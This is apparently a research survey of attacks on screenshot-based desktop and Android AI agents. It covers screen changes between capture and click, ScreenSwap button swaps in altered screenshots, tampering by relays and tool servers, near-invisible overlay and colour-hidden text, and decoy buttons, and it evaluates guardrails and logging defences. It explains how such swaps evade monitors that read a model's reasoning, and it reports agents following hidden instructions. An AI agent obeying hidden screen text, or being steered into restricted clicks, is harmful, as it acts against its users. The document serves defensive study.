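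Su and colleagues also found the check much slower, at 1.4 seconds per click. Xu measured less than 0.1 seconds per check, about half of it spent taking the new screenshot. The set-up probably accounts for much of the difference. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which timed the software around the model, found that a screenshot request in OSWorld took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on average.

A slow check is a security risk as well as an inconvenience, because the screen can change again between the second screenshot and the click. Xu didn't test an attack in this interval. His attacker is a program on the same computer, which may be able to detect the second screenshot and react to it. That could make the interval easier to exploit than it would be for a web page, whose changes have to be timed by guesswork.

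The second screenshot also comes through the same capture route as the first, so comparing them shows whether they differ but not whether either matches the screen. If an attacker alters both in the same way, for example by replacing the screenshot file each time before the agent reads it, the images will match and the check will pass. Xu's threat model rules out changes to the agent's code but doesn't include a second source for the screenshots.

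### What to do when the screen has changed

After a check cancels a click, the agent still has to finish the task. Giving the model the new screenshot and letting it choose again opens another gap between screenshot and click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested this in November by having the agent click a balloon as it moved across the screen. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, took about 5.3 seconds to respond in one test. The table shows successes in 100 trials.

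| Balloon's movement | Keep the first click | Run the model again | Update the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels | 0 | 99 | 100 |

At the lowest speed in the table, the first click still hit the balloon, but running the model again took so long that the second click missed. Rerunning the model worked only when the balloon jumped once and then stayed put. The third method keeps the decision to click the balloon and updates only its position from the latest image, in about a millisecond. But it requires a separate rule for each kind of task, and it can't help if the decision itself is out of date. In another test, a trading signal reversed while the model was working, so the agent had to decide again.

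Chen and Wang did not include an attacker, but their results suggest that one could at least block an agent that always starts over by keeping the page in motion. NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, limits this risk by allowing at most two cancellations of each kind per step. It uses a small model to check the screen ten times per second, can interrupt the main model as soon as a dialog or error appears, and checks the target again before the click. On the 49 web tasks, it raised the success rate with MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 39.5 to 44.2 percent. The target had changed before 15.9 percent of aimed actions without the final check and before 3.6 percent with it. But NightWatch also works from pixels, so it too misses transparent elements.

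Jiang and colleagues would prefer to fix this in the browser. An agent could send its click with a condition, such as the identity and position of the intended element, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. Or the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. Either change would make checking the target and clicking it one indivisible step, which the web does not yet support.

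### Gaps on later models

Faster models would leave attackers less time, but measurements from later in 2026 don't show a uniform increase in speed. These measurements also cover different parts of a step, so they are only roughly comparable with Xu's 6.51 seconds.

*UI-Mate* (2026), published in August, shows the clearest improvement. In one run on a server tuned for speed, its 27-billion-parameter model took a median of 2.11 seconds per call, and a complete step took 3.03 seconds. Models that run on a phone can be slower. In September, *PastForward* (2026) measured an average of 8.57 seconds of model time per step on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Models that reason at length before acting can take even longer. The averages that Su and colleagues report for MiMo-V2.6-Flash on desktop tasks imply about 16 seconds of model time per step.

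*GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites a figure of 0.7 seconds per decision for V-Droid, one of the faster phone agents, which scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out an answer. A full step still takes V-Droid 4.3 seconds, mostly because a second model updates its memory. Xu's attacks wait a fixed one second, so they would come too late if the gap between screenshot and action were only 0.7 seconds. An attacker could shorten the delay, since a computer can draw a new window in tens of milliseconds.

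## March 2026: software that alters the screenshot on its way to the model

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues described how an attacker could use software between the display and the model to swap two buttons in a screenshot without changing the screen itself. A monitor that watches the page for changes, like the one Jiang and colleagues built against timing attacks, would not detect the swap.

### The visual confused deputy

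Liu and colleagues call the general weakness the visual confused deputy, after Hardy's compiler. In their definition, it occurs when the coordinates of the model's action fall on one element of the real display while the model meant another:

*e*<sub>actual</sub> ≠ *e*<sub>perceived</sub>.

They give three causes. The model can make a grounding error on an accurate screenshot, a compromised runtime or intermediary can alter the screenshot, or the screen can change before the click arrives. The definition doesn't require an attacker or any harm, so it covers a stray click on the wrong menu as well as one that deletes an account.

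Using one name for accidents and attacks obscures which failures can be detected by comparing the screenshot the model received with the display. This comparison can reveal that someone altered the screenshot or that the screen changed after the capture, since the click then corresponds to different elements in the two images. It cannot reveal a grounding error, because the images match and the click is wrong in both.

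### ScreenSwap

The demonstration, ScreenSwap, is set in a company whose security team shares a server with AI agents. One agent handles routine alerts. The dashboard it uses also has a restricted button for resetting credentials. An attacker has compromised the agent's runtime through a malicious tool server.

Liu and colleagues built the dashboard and ran it on a virtual display of 1024×768 pixels. A script located the two buttons:

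| Button | Top left corner | Size | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge Alert | (735, 320) | 260×38 | (865, 339) |
| Admin: Reset Credentials | (735, 518) | 260×40 | (865, 538) |

Each centre is the corner plus half the size, for example (735 + 130, 320 + 19) = (865, 339). The script copied the pixels of both buttons, resized each copy to fit the other button's space and pasted it there. In the altered screenshot, "Acknowledge Alert" is centred at (865, 538). To acknowledge the alert, a model clicks at that point, but on the real display the click lands on "Admin: Reset Credentials".

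The swap takes eight lines of code, plus about 30 to find the buttons. Unlike the image patches of Aichberger and colleagues, it needs no optimisation or access to the model's weights. Stretching a button from 38 to 40 rows blurs its text a little, so Liu and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the result pixel-perfect, but the model has no original to compare it with.

The demonstration did not call a model. The script itself clicked at (865, 538), and the dashboard opened a dialog titled "Admin Action: Reset Credentials". The test shows where such a click goes but does not measure how often the attack would succeed. A current model would very probably click a wide, clearly labelled button where it sees one, so the lack of a model call is not the weakest part of the argument.

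The dialog is a bigger gap, because the test ended when it opened, before any credentials were reset. A real agent would take another screenshot, see a request to confirm an administrator's action and quite possibly stop. The phone agents that Qian and colleagues tested almost never confirmed a deletion unless they were given a false explanation. The ScreenSwap attacker would have to disguise the dialog as well.

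Liu and colleagues also call the outcome privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions an account should not have. But the dashboard accepted the click, so the agent's session could already open the reset dialog. If the server behind the dashboard had checked the account's role, it could have refused the request regardless of what caused the click.

### Why a compromised runtime would bother

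An attacker who controls the runtime could click at (865, 538) without using the model. This objection is mostly right about the attack as Liu and colleagues set it up, because the swap gives the attacker no new access.

Altering the screenshot makes the attack harder to detect. The model accurately reports that it intends to acknowledge a routine alert, so a monitor that reads its reasoning finds nothing wrong. The click that reaches the display is also the one the model requested. Liu and colleagues point out that a log with the click and the altered screenshot looks consistent. An investigator would see the discrepancy only with an authentic screenshot taken directly from the display.

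How much this helps depends on who keeps records. Suppose the runtime and the model's provider each log the screenshot and the click, and the attacker is either in the runtime or in a relay between the two. The logs would then look like this:

| Attack | Runtime's log | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime swaps the buttons | Altered image, click at (865, 538) | Altered image, click at (865, 538) |
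| Runtime changes the click | Whatever the attacker writes | True image, click at (865, 339) |
| Relay swaps the buttons | True image, click at (865, 538) | Altered image, click at (865, 538) |
| Relay changes the click | True image, click at (865, 538) | True image, click at (865, 339) |

If the runtime changes the model's click, the provider's log does not match what happened on the dashboard, which points to tampering. If the runtime instead swaps the buttons in the screenshot, both logs match each other and the outcome. When a relay makes either change, the runtime's log shows an accurate screenshot and a click on the wrong button. This looks like a mistake by the model, and only the provider's log shows that it was not.

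*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) proposes logging a hash of each screenshot, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does, and linking every click to the screenshot that prompted it. This would help if the hash were taken from the display before any untrusted software handled the image. A hash computed after the swap would only confirm that the log holds the same false image the model received. An investigator would also have to allow for legitimate resizing, which changes the hash.

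### Attackers who control only the image

The objection fails if the attacker can reach the screenshot but cannot click. The clearest example is on Android, where Zhang and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an app with access to shared storage can replace the agent's screenshot file before the PC fetches it. As in action rebinding, the agent taps where the app can't.

Tool servers are a less convincing case. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that these servers can return images to the agent's software, and warns that malformed images could exploit flaws in the programs that open them. A valid image with two buttons swapped could mislead the agent without exploiting any such flaw.

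But a server that takes screenshots often controls the mouse too. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found servers that offered screenshots, mouse movement and keyboard input without checking who was calling. An attacker who compromised one of these servers could click directly, and any outside program that could reach the server could click without compromising it. An image-only attack makes sense against a tool server only if the developer has put capture and input in separate components.

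A relay is a service that passes requests from many customers to several model providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that a relay ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read everything that passes between them. It can also rewrite both the screenshot and the model's answer. Changing "339" to "538" in a reply takes less work than editing an image, so the objection still holds for most relay operators.

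If providers signed their replies, a relay could no longer alter a click unnoticed. It could still alter the screenshot, and the provider would then sign a reply based on the altered image. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the request too.

Xie and colleagues protect both directions with a relay called AEGIS. The part that handles the messages runs in an enclave, an area of the processor that the relay's operator can neither read nor modify. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks an attestation, a hardware-backed signed statement of which program is running there. If *b* is the request, *r* the provider's reply, and *b′* and *r′* the versions that arrive, the design aims to guarantee

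*b′* = *b* and *r′* = *r*.

In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack: rewritten commands, substituted software packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets. It added about six milliseconds per request. The researchers didn't test altered screenshots, but the guarantee for *b* should cover an image like any other part of the request. The guarantee doesn't help if the image is already false when it reaches the relay.

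### Compromises on record

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine of them (2.1 percent), one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into the traffic. Two relays used triggers to avoid detection, 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted account.

Attackers have also compromised legitimate relay software. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects programs to many model providers. Trend Micro found that the code searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets and installed a backdoor that could run further commands. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* later described flaws that let an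 ordinary user of the relay become its administrator. Obsidian warned that this user could then rewrite model responses to direct an agent's browser actions.

None of these accounts describes an altered screenshot. They show that attackers reach a position from which they could alter one, but also that they have easier ways to profit from that position. They can use stolen credentials at once, and an agent that doesn't ask for approval runs a rewritten command immediately, so an attacker has little reason to edit its screenshots. When Liu, Shou and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, they counted 401 sessions of the coding agent Codex that were already running without asking for approval.

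An attacker would have more reason to swap buttons where someone checks the commands or reads the reasoning. Users may also struggle to detect the swap. In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that some agents come bundled with their own browser or virtual machine, which users have no reliable way to verify.

### The claim that agents usually miss

Liu and colleagues argue that an error caused by an altered screenshot would pass for an ordinary mistake, because 56.7 percent of agents' actions already miss their target. They take this figure from *OSWorld-MCP*, a benchmark by Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), but the benchmark did not measure how often actions miss their target.

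In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia and colleagues gave models desktop tasks and let them choose at each step between clicking and calling a ready-made tool. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3 percent of the tasks with a limit of 50 steps, which leaves 56.7 percent uncompleted. The paper reports how many tasks the agents completed, how well they used the tools and how many steps they took, but no rate of missed clicks, so the 56.7 percent figure is almost certainly a task failure rate. A later version of the paper revises the score to 45.0 percent, which would make the failure rate 55.0 percent.

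A high failure rate is compatible with few misses. Claude 4 Sonnet took about 20 steps per task. If tasks failed only because of missed actions, and one miss was always fatal, a success rate of 43.3 percent would require each step to succeed with probability

0.433<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.959.

That is a miss rate of about 4 percent. The true rate could be higher, because agents can recover from some misses, or lower, because they also fail through bad plans or by running out of steps.

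The failure rate is also out of date. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9 percent on a verified version of the original OSWorld tasks in July 2025. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent and the best agent at 90.2. Scores are low again on the harder OSWorld 2.0, but Epoch AI attributes this to long tasks in which an agent must complete the entire workflow. The low scores therefore don't show that agents have become worse at clicking.

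Grounding benchmarks come closer to what Liu and colleagues needed. ScreenSpot-Pro asks a model to locate elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where many targets are tiny. Liu and colleagues cite the first three scores below, and the rest appeared in papers from September and October 2026.

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy (%) | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | Liu and colleagues |
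| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| GroundAnything | 76.0 | *GroundAnything* |
| KV-Ground-8B with DART | 80.9 | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.5 with step-by-step cropping | 87.9 | *MHVF* |

Liu and colleagues expected grounding errors to persist for the foreseeable future. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results that show how much the best systems have improved on the ones Liu and colleagues cite. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test, *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.6 percent accuracy.

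Models still have difficulty locating small icons. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), from November, a method that zooms in on promising areas raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in computer-aided design software from 14.1 to 40.6 percent. By contrast, each ScreenSwap button is a quarter of the screen's width and has a text label, and the buttons' centres are 199 pixels apart. To make a simple aiming error, a model would have to miss the correct button entirely and hit the middle of a restricted one.

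Better grounding therefore makes the attack harder to pass off as an ordinary misclick. All else being equal, a wrong click is about 13 times stronger evidence of tampering if agents normally miss 4.4 percent of their targets, as on ScreenSpot-V2, than if they miss 56.7 percent (56.7 / 4.4 ≈ 13). The attack also becomes more reliable, because an accurate model hits the relocated button more often. A swap must raise the rate of wrong actions, because it turns clicks that would have been right into wrong ones. Liu and colleagues say instead that the attack leaves this rate unchanged and only shifts where wrong actions land.

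Ordinary errors can still help hide an attack. A company whose agents make 10,000 clicks a day would see 100 misses at an error rate of 1 percent, and one planted click among them could easily escape attention. Jones and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 that doesn't depend on error rates. They wrote that a misdirected click is a valid system action and "often indistinguishable from a legitimate one".

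### A guardrail with two channels

Liu and colleagues' defence is a separate program that checks each click before it reaches the display. It receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the model's stated reasoning, and evaluates the target and the reasoning separately.

For the target, it cuts out a square of 100×100 pixels around the click. A small neural network converts this image into a list of 384 numbers, *x*, and the guardrail compares the list with those of reference images, some of restricted buttons and some of permitted ones. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists follow the same pattern. The margin is

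*m* = max cos(*x*, restricted) − max cos(*x*, permitted).

If *m* is positive, the closest match is a restricted button and the guardrail blocks the click. It checks the agent's reasoning in the same way, comparing it with reference sentences such as "reset all user credentials and passwords" and "acknowledge a routine alert notification". Either check can block the click by itself, and together they take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

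On the dashboard, the guardrail was correct in all eight scenarios, with a margin of +0.46 for the restricted button. The largest test used 260 real screenshots from 26 applications in ScreenSpot-Pro. For each screenshot, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, for a total of 1,040 clicks. The best version relied on the image channel and used the text channel to block additional clicks. It caught 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones. Its F1 score was 0.915, compared with 0.889 for the image channel alone.

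An F1 of 0.915 is less impressive than it sounds, because three quarters of the clicks were wrong by design. A program that blocked every click would catch all the wrong ones, and three quarters of its blocks would be justified, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.857.

In normal use, most clicks are correct. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 are wrong. At the measured rates, the guardrail would stop about 44 of the wrong clicks and 106 correct ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.44. An agent that needed 20 correct clicks for a task would have about two of them blocked.

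The image channel also depends on dangerous buttons looking dangerous. In another test by Liu and colleagues, 10 of 20 clicks on plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm" were harmful. The image channel blocked none of the harmful clicks, so its F1 was 0. The text channel classified all 20 correctly, but in the harmful cases the harmful action was explicit in the reasoning, for example "Sending stolen API keys to external server".

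An agent misled by a swapped screenshot would describe its action as harmless. If an attacker exchanged two grey buttons, the target would look ordinary too, and both channels would let the click through. The guardrail does not check whether the target matches the reasoning, although a mismatch between them defines a visual confused deputy. In a test on 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer use, it blocked all seven harmful clicks. Liu and colleagues count only one of these as a genuine mismatch, a click on "Install Now" when the agent intended "Cancel". The guardrail blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

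### The checker needs its own screenshot

All these tests used authentic screenshots. If the guardrail received the same altered image as the model, it would make the same mistake:

| Guardrail's screenshot | Target at (865, 538) | Model's reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Admin: Reset Credentials | Acknowledge the alert | Block |
| Altered | Acknowledge Alert | Acknowledge the alert | Allow |

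Liu and colleagues tested the case in the first row. The case in the second row follows from how the guardrail works, and it explains why they say the guardrail only "partially addresses" altered screenshots. To stop ScreenSwap, the guardrail must capture the display by a route the attacker doesn't control. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, for instance, the host computer could read the machine's frame buffer from outside.

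A second capture is not enough if the runtime can bypass the check. The runtime in the demonstration had direct access to the display, so a compromised one could click without notifying the guardrail. All clicks must therefore pass through the guardrail, which must take the coordinates from the click it is about to carry out. The model's reasoning would have to come directly from the provider, since a compromised runtime could make up a harmless explanation.

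A checker with an independent capture can also compare it with the image the model received, which is simpler than judging whether a button looks dangerous. In ScreenSwap, the images differ only within the two buttons, which cover 260 × 38 + 260 × 40 = 20,280 pixels, or 2.6 percent of the screen. This comparison would work for grey buttons too. But the checker would need a trustworthy copy of the model's image and would have to account for resizing and for ordinary changes on the screen between the two captures.

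A checker can also work without screenshots. AgentSentinel, the system by Hu and colleagues, monitors the operating system for sensitive actions such as starting a program, changing a file or opening a network connection. It pauses each one, compares it with the agent's task, and allows or stops it. In 60 attack scenarios, it defended successfully 79.6 percent of the time on average, while attacks on four models without it succeeded 87 percent of the time. An altered screenshot can't hide a deleted file from AgentSentinel. The system would probably be less useful on the ScreenSwap dashboard if the accounts were on a remote server, because acknowledging an alert and resetting credentials could both appear as encrypted traffic from the same program to the same address.

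## July to September 2026: phone screenshots that differ from what the user sees

The owner of a phone can watch an agent work and stop it, but this safeguard can fail because the agent's screenshot can contain things the owner doesn't notice on the phone. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that exploit this on five open-source Android agents. They also tested an attack that alters the screenshot after the phone has saved it. A September study tested text hidden in the app the agent was operating.

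### Five agents and a malicious app

The five agents were AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All run on a PC and control the phone through ADB. Mobile-Agent-v3 used the model Qwen3-VL, Open-AutoGLM used AutoGLM-9B, and the other three used GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner has installed a malicious app, which runs in the background. The phone is not rooted, so Android's usual restrictions apply to the app, and the attacker can't modify Android, the agent or the model. The researchers used a Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Moto G100 with Android 15, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. These are the attacks on what the agent sees:

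| Attack | Permission the app needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-transparent text | Draw over other apps | The model read the text | 18 to 20 of 20 for every model |
| Text behind rounded corners | Draw over other apps | The agent recognised the text | Worked on all five agents |
| Fake login screen | Accessibility services | The agent typed the password | 20 of 20 on all five agents |
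| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | The model read the added content | 19 or 20 of 20 on four agents |

The other three attacks intercept text that the agent types, in two different ways, or make the PC run the attacker's commands.

According to the paper's summary, a malicious app can hijack an agent without privileged permissions, but every attack in the table needs one. Android does not grant the overlay permission by default, as *MobileProbe* (2026), a November study of mobile agents, notes. The app therefore has to persuade the owner to grant it, which was unnecessary for the action rebinding of Qian and colleagues. Once granted, though, the permission is more useful to the app when there is an agent on the phone. In *Cloak and Dagger*, a malicious app needed accessibility services to enter its own taps, whereas here the agent can tap for it.

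The fake login screen differs from the other attacks because the owner could see it too. The malicious app waits for WeChat to open and covers it with an imitation within 50 milliseconds. The agent's screenshot accurately shows the imitation, so the attack relies on deceptive content, as pop-ups already did in 2024.

### Text too faint to notice

In the first attack, the app covers the screen with a transparent overlay containing faint text. Taps pass through the overlay, so the phone works normally. Black text at 3 percent opacity changes a white pixel from 255 to 0.97 × 255 ≈ 247. A person would probably overlook a difference of 8 levels, but the screenshot preserves it exactly.

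Zhang and colleagues showed a harmless sentence at five opacities from 2 to 20 percent to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V, Qwen3-VL-Plus and AutoGLM-Phone. Low contrast was clearly not much of an obstacle, since the models failed to read the sentence in only four of 600 trials, three at 2 percent opacity and one at 5 percent. However, the sentence was always the same, and a perfect score in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 86 percent.

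The evidence that people can't see the text is weaker. The researchers put the limit of human vision at about 5 percent opacity, based on a 1968 study of contrast perception, but did not test whether people could see their overlays. At 20 percent, black text on a white page is easy to see because it is 51 levels darker than its background. Only the results at 2 and 5 percent are relevant to hidden text.

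### Pixels behind the corners

Many phone screens have rounded corners and a hole or notch for the camera, but the frame buffer is a full rectangle. The extra pixels appear in screenshots but aren't visible on the phone. Android gives apps the radius of the corners and the position of the cutouts so that developers can keep buttons clear of them. An attacker can use the same information to place text in the hidden areas.

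The edge of a corner is an arc of radius *R*, centred *R* pixels from both sides of the screen. At a distance *y* below the top edge, Pythagoras' theorem gives the width of the hidden strip:

*w* = *R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²).

The Pixel 4 has a corner radius of 132 pixels. At *y* = 12, this gives

*w* = 132 − √(132² − 120²) = 132 − √3,024 ≈ 77 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues round this to 78. Another 20 pixels down, the strip is 46 pixels wide. The test command had 14 characters, so the lettering must have been tiny or spread over more than one corner. All five agents still recognised it, on screens with corner radii from 80 to 150 pixels.

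In both attacks the screenshot matches the frame buffer but not what the owner can see.

### Changing the file before the PC fetches it

Four of the agents have the phone save each screenshot to shared storage, then fetch it in a separate step. In 100 trials, Zhang and colleagues measured intervals of 50 to 500 milliseconds between the two steps, with an average of about 210. The longest interval occurred because Mobile-Agent-v3 deliberately waits half a second.

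A malicious app with access to shared storage checks every 5 to 10 milliseconds for a new screenshot. When one appears, the app adds its own content and saves the file again before the PC fetches it. The file's path is predictable because the agents' code is public and the agents either reuse one file name or number the files in order.

This worked in 19 of 20 trials against AppAgent and in all 20 against AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM. MobA was immune because it streams the image directly to the PC, which leaves no file on the phone for another app to change. The researchers' overview table lists MobA only as harder to attack, but their description of its design supports calling it immune.

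In these trials the app added faint text or an icon, but an app that can rewrite the screenshot file could change anything in it, for instance by swapping two buttons, as in ScreenSwap on the desktop. The phone's display doesn't change, so an owner watching it closely would see no sign of the swap until the agent tapped the wrong button. The attacker needs to hide the alteration only from someone who later checks the records, such as the screenshots that AppAgent and AppAgentX keep in a log on the PC.

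### Hiding content in colour

To make altered screenshots look normal in such a log, Zhang and colleagues also hid content in the image's colours without changing its brightness. Software can describe a pixel by its brightness, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which measure how far it leans towards blue and red. People are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness. Raising Cr by 3, for example, turns a grey pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 200, 200) into roughly (204, 198, 200). Its brightness stays the same:

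0.299 × 204 + 0.587 × 198 + 0.114 × 200 ≈ 200.

An appendix to the study gives the smallest change at which each model always recovered the hidden content, on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Model | Text in Cb | Text in Cr | Icon in Cb | Icon in Cr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| GLM-4V | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| AutoGLM-9B | 15 | 11 | 29 | 20 |

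Gemini 3 Pro always recognised icons when Cb changed by 4 and Cr by 3, and it sometimes read text when Cb changed by 2 and Cr by 1.

GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus have identical results here and in the appendix's three other tests. That would be a strange coincidence for two separate models and may be a copying error. Zhang and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, again without testing people. That is plausible for a change of 1 or 2, but a change of 29 in Cb shifts a pixel's blue value by about 51, and a person might well notice the tint.

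The researchers also suggest that an attacker could send such a picture through a messaging app, without needing a malicious app on the victim's phone. The picture would enter the agent's screenshot when the owner opened it. They did not test this, and it may be hard to do because messaging services often compress pictures as JPEGs, which discards much of the fine colour detail that carries the hidden text.

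### Reading hidden text and obeying it

The tests of faint text, hidden corners and altered files measured whether a model could read the added content, not whether an agent would abandon its task because of it.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this once, against AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a WeChat message to a friend. Faint text on the screen, disguised as a system notice, contained an instruction to wait three seconds before the next screenshot. An altered screenshot then contained an instruction to type something else. AppAgent did so, and a flaw in how it builds commands made the PC run part of the typed text as a command. The command was harmless, but a real attacker could have taken over the computer.

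The case shows that an agent can obey hidden text, but not how often this happens. The first step may not have contributed much, because a pause before the next screenshot doesn't lengthen the time between saving the file and fetching it. That time depends on the agent's program. The file attack had already worked against AppAgent 19 times out of 20 without the pause.

Evidence from outside phones suggests that models differ far more in whether they comply with text in an image than in whether they can read it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026) presented models with harmful requests written in images. When the text had low contrast, the attacks succeeded 7.6 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 41.7 percent on Qwen3-VL. Without the change in contrast, the rates were 6.0 and 43.4 percent. Success therefore depended much more on the model than on the contrast. An instruction to tap a button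 looks much less objectionable than a harmful request, so an agent might follow it more often.

### Hidden text built into an app

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, directly measured agents' obedience. They call the mismatch between what people and agents perceive in a user interface (UI) "human-agent UI desynchronization". Their attacker publishes an altered version of an app and chooses its hidden content in advance, without knowing what users will ask their agents to do. The app draws in its own window, so it doesn't need permission to draw over other apps.

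For agents that use screenshots, the altered app contains a decoy button in the camera cutout, where the hardware partly covers it. Faint text on either side gives the agent a reason to tap the button. The text on the left might claim that file sharing is locked, and the text on the right that the button unlocks it. The letters differ from their background by 12 levels out of 255, about the same as black text at 4.7 percent opacity on white.

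The researchers automated the choice of text. A language model first drafts messages for nine strategies, such as claiming that the app isn't ready or recommending a shortcut. Each strategy receives a score:

score = share of sample tasks in which the agent taps the decoy first − λ × size of the change to the app.

The weight λ sets the penalty for conspicuous changes. For the best strategy, the program tries removing each message in turn and drops any whose removal raises the score. The language model then writes several versions of the remaining messages, and the program keeps the combination that works best. The whole process took about 13 minutes on average.

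Li and colleagues tested agents on 546 tasks in 13 open-source apps. They used different tasks for evaluation than for tuning the text. They counted an agent as misled if it tapped the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs. The average rate was 67.2 percent in working apps, and 77.4 percent when the researchers altered the agent's input directly and counted only its first action.

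Both averages include three agents that read only structured text, for which the attack used hidden labels instead of faint pixels. Of the other two agents, AppAgent relies on vision alone and M3A combines screenshots with text. The table shows how often these two tapped the decoy in working apps, in percent.

| Agent and model | Original tasks | Reworded tasks | New tasks | Tasks the app can't do |
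|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent, Qwen3.5-Flash | 84.2 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 70.8 |
| AppAgent, GPT-4o | 80.8 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| M3A, Qwen3.5-Flash | 75.0 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| M3A, GPT-4o | 90.9 | 87.7 | 98.5 | 86.8 |
| M3A, Gemma 4 E4B | 80.6 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 75.7 |

The last column deserves less weight because an agent with an impossible task has no correct button to choose. The rates are high even without that column, and adding a button doesn't fully explain them. In a separate test across all five agents, decoys that were only made to sound attractive or safe misled the agents 11.7 percent of the time on average. False claims about the state of the app misled them 42.3 percent of the time, and combining such a claim with a supposed shortcut raised the rate to 69.3 percent.

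The position and shape of the cutout mattered less. Across several designs, AppAgent tapped the decoy as its first action in 65 to 79 percent of tasks, and M3A did so in 68 to 85 percent.

The agents had more trouble reading here than in the July tests. The researchers found that in 63.8 percent of the cases where a vision-based agent resisted the working app but not the altered input, the agent had failed to recognise the hidden text. In another 18.8 percent, it recognised the text but chose a legitimate control anyway. Noticing faint words in the middle of a task is probably harder than reading a test sentence.

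With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the text-only agent AutoDroid tapped the decoy in 43.3 percent of the supported tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.1 percent at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that with more reasoning, the model repeatedly uses the false message as evidence. They did not repeat this test with screenshots.

The decoy did nothing harmful, and it is unclear how much an attacker would gain from a harmful one. Someone who controls an app can already see whatever the user enters in it. A tap on a decoy becomes valuable to an attacker if it leads the agent to provide something more, such as a password for another service or approval for a purchase.

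### Unnoticed is not the same as invisible

Li and colleagues also tested whether people see the faint text. They showed screenshots to 186 people and had nine others use the altered app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the text unprompted, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of similar viewers who would notice it is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/195</sup> ≈ 1.5 percent.

The answers changed when the researchers told the 186 people where to look. Of these, 37.1 percent still couldn't see the text, and 21.5 percent could see it only after zooming in or turning up the brightness. The remaining 41 percent or so could apparently see it without doing either. Two of the nine people with the app could faintly see it.

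The contrast was close to that of 5 percent opacity, so this is also the best available check on the July study's limit. It supports the claim that an owner who glances at the phone will miss the text, but not that text below 5 percent is strictly invisible. It also doesn't show how many people would notice the decoy, which the camera only partly covers.

### Fixes inside the agent

Streaming, which MobA already does, is the simplest fix that Zhang and colleagues propose. It removes the opportunity to alter the file but doesn't protect against content already in the frame buffer, so MobA remained vulnerable to faint text and hidden corners. The researchers also suggest comparing several screenshots taken in quick succession, which fails if the app alters them all in the same way.

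For faint text, the researchers propose increasing the contrast before the model sees the image. Whether this helps depends on the background. If the agent doubles each pixel value's distance from 128 and limits the results to between 0 and 255, black text at 2 percent opacity on white disappears, because the text (250) and the background (255) both become 255. On a grey background of 150, the same text has a value of 147. The background becomes 172 and the text 166, which doubles the difference from 3 to 6 and makes the text easier for the model to read. Contrast enhancement seems more useful in a separate program that looks for text a person would have missed.

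Li and colleagues suggest blurring, compressing or shrinking the image instead, and also warning the model in its standing instructions, but they tested none of these defenses. In support of shrinking, they note that small models such as Gemma 4 often ignored the faint text, perhaps because these models receive less detail. But M3A with Gemma 4 still tapped the decoy in at least 75 percent of tasks in every category, possibly because M3A also reads the interface as text.

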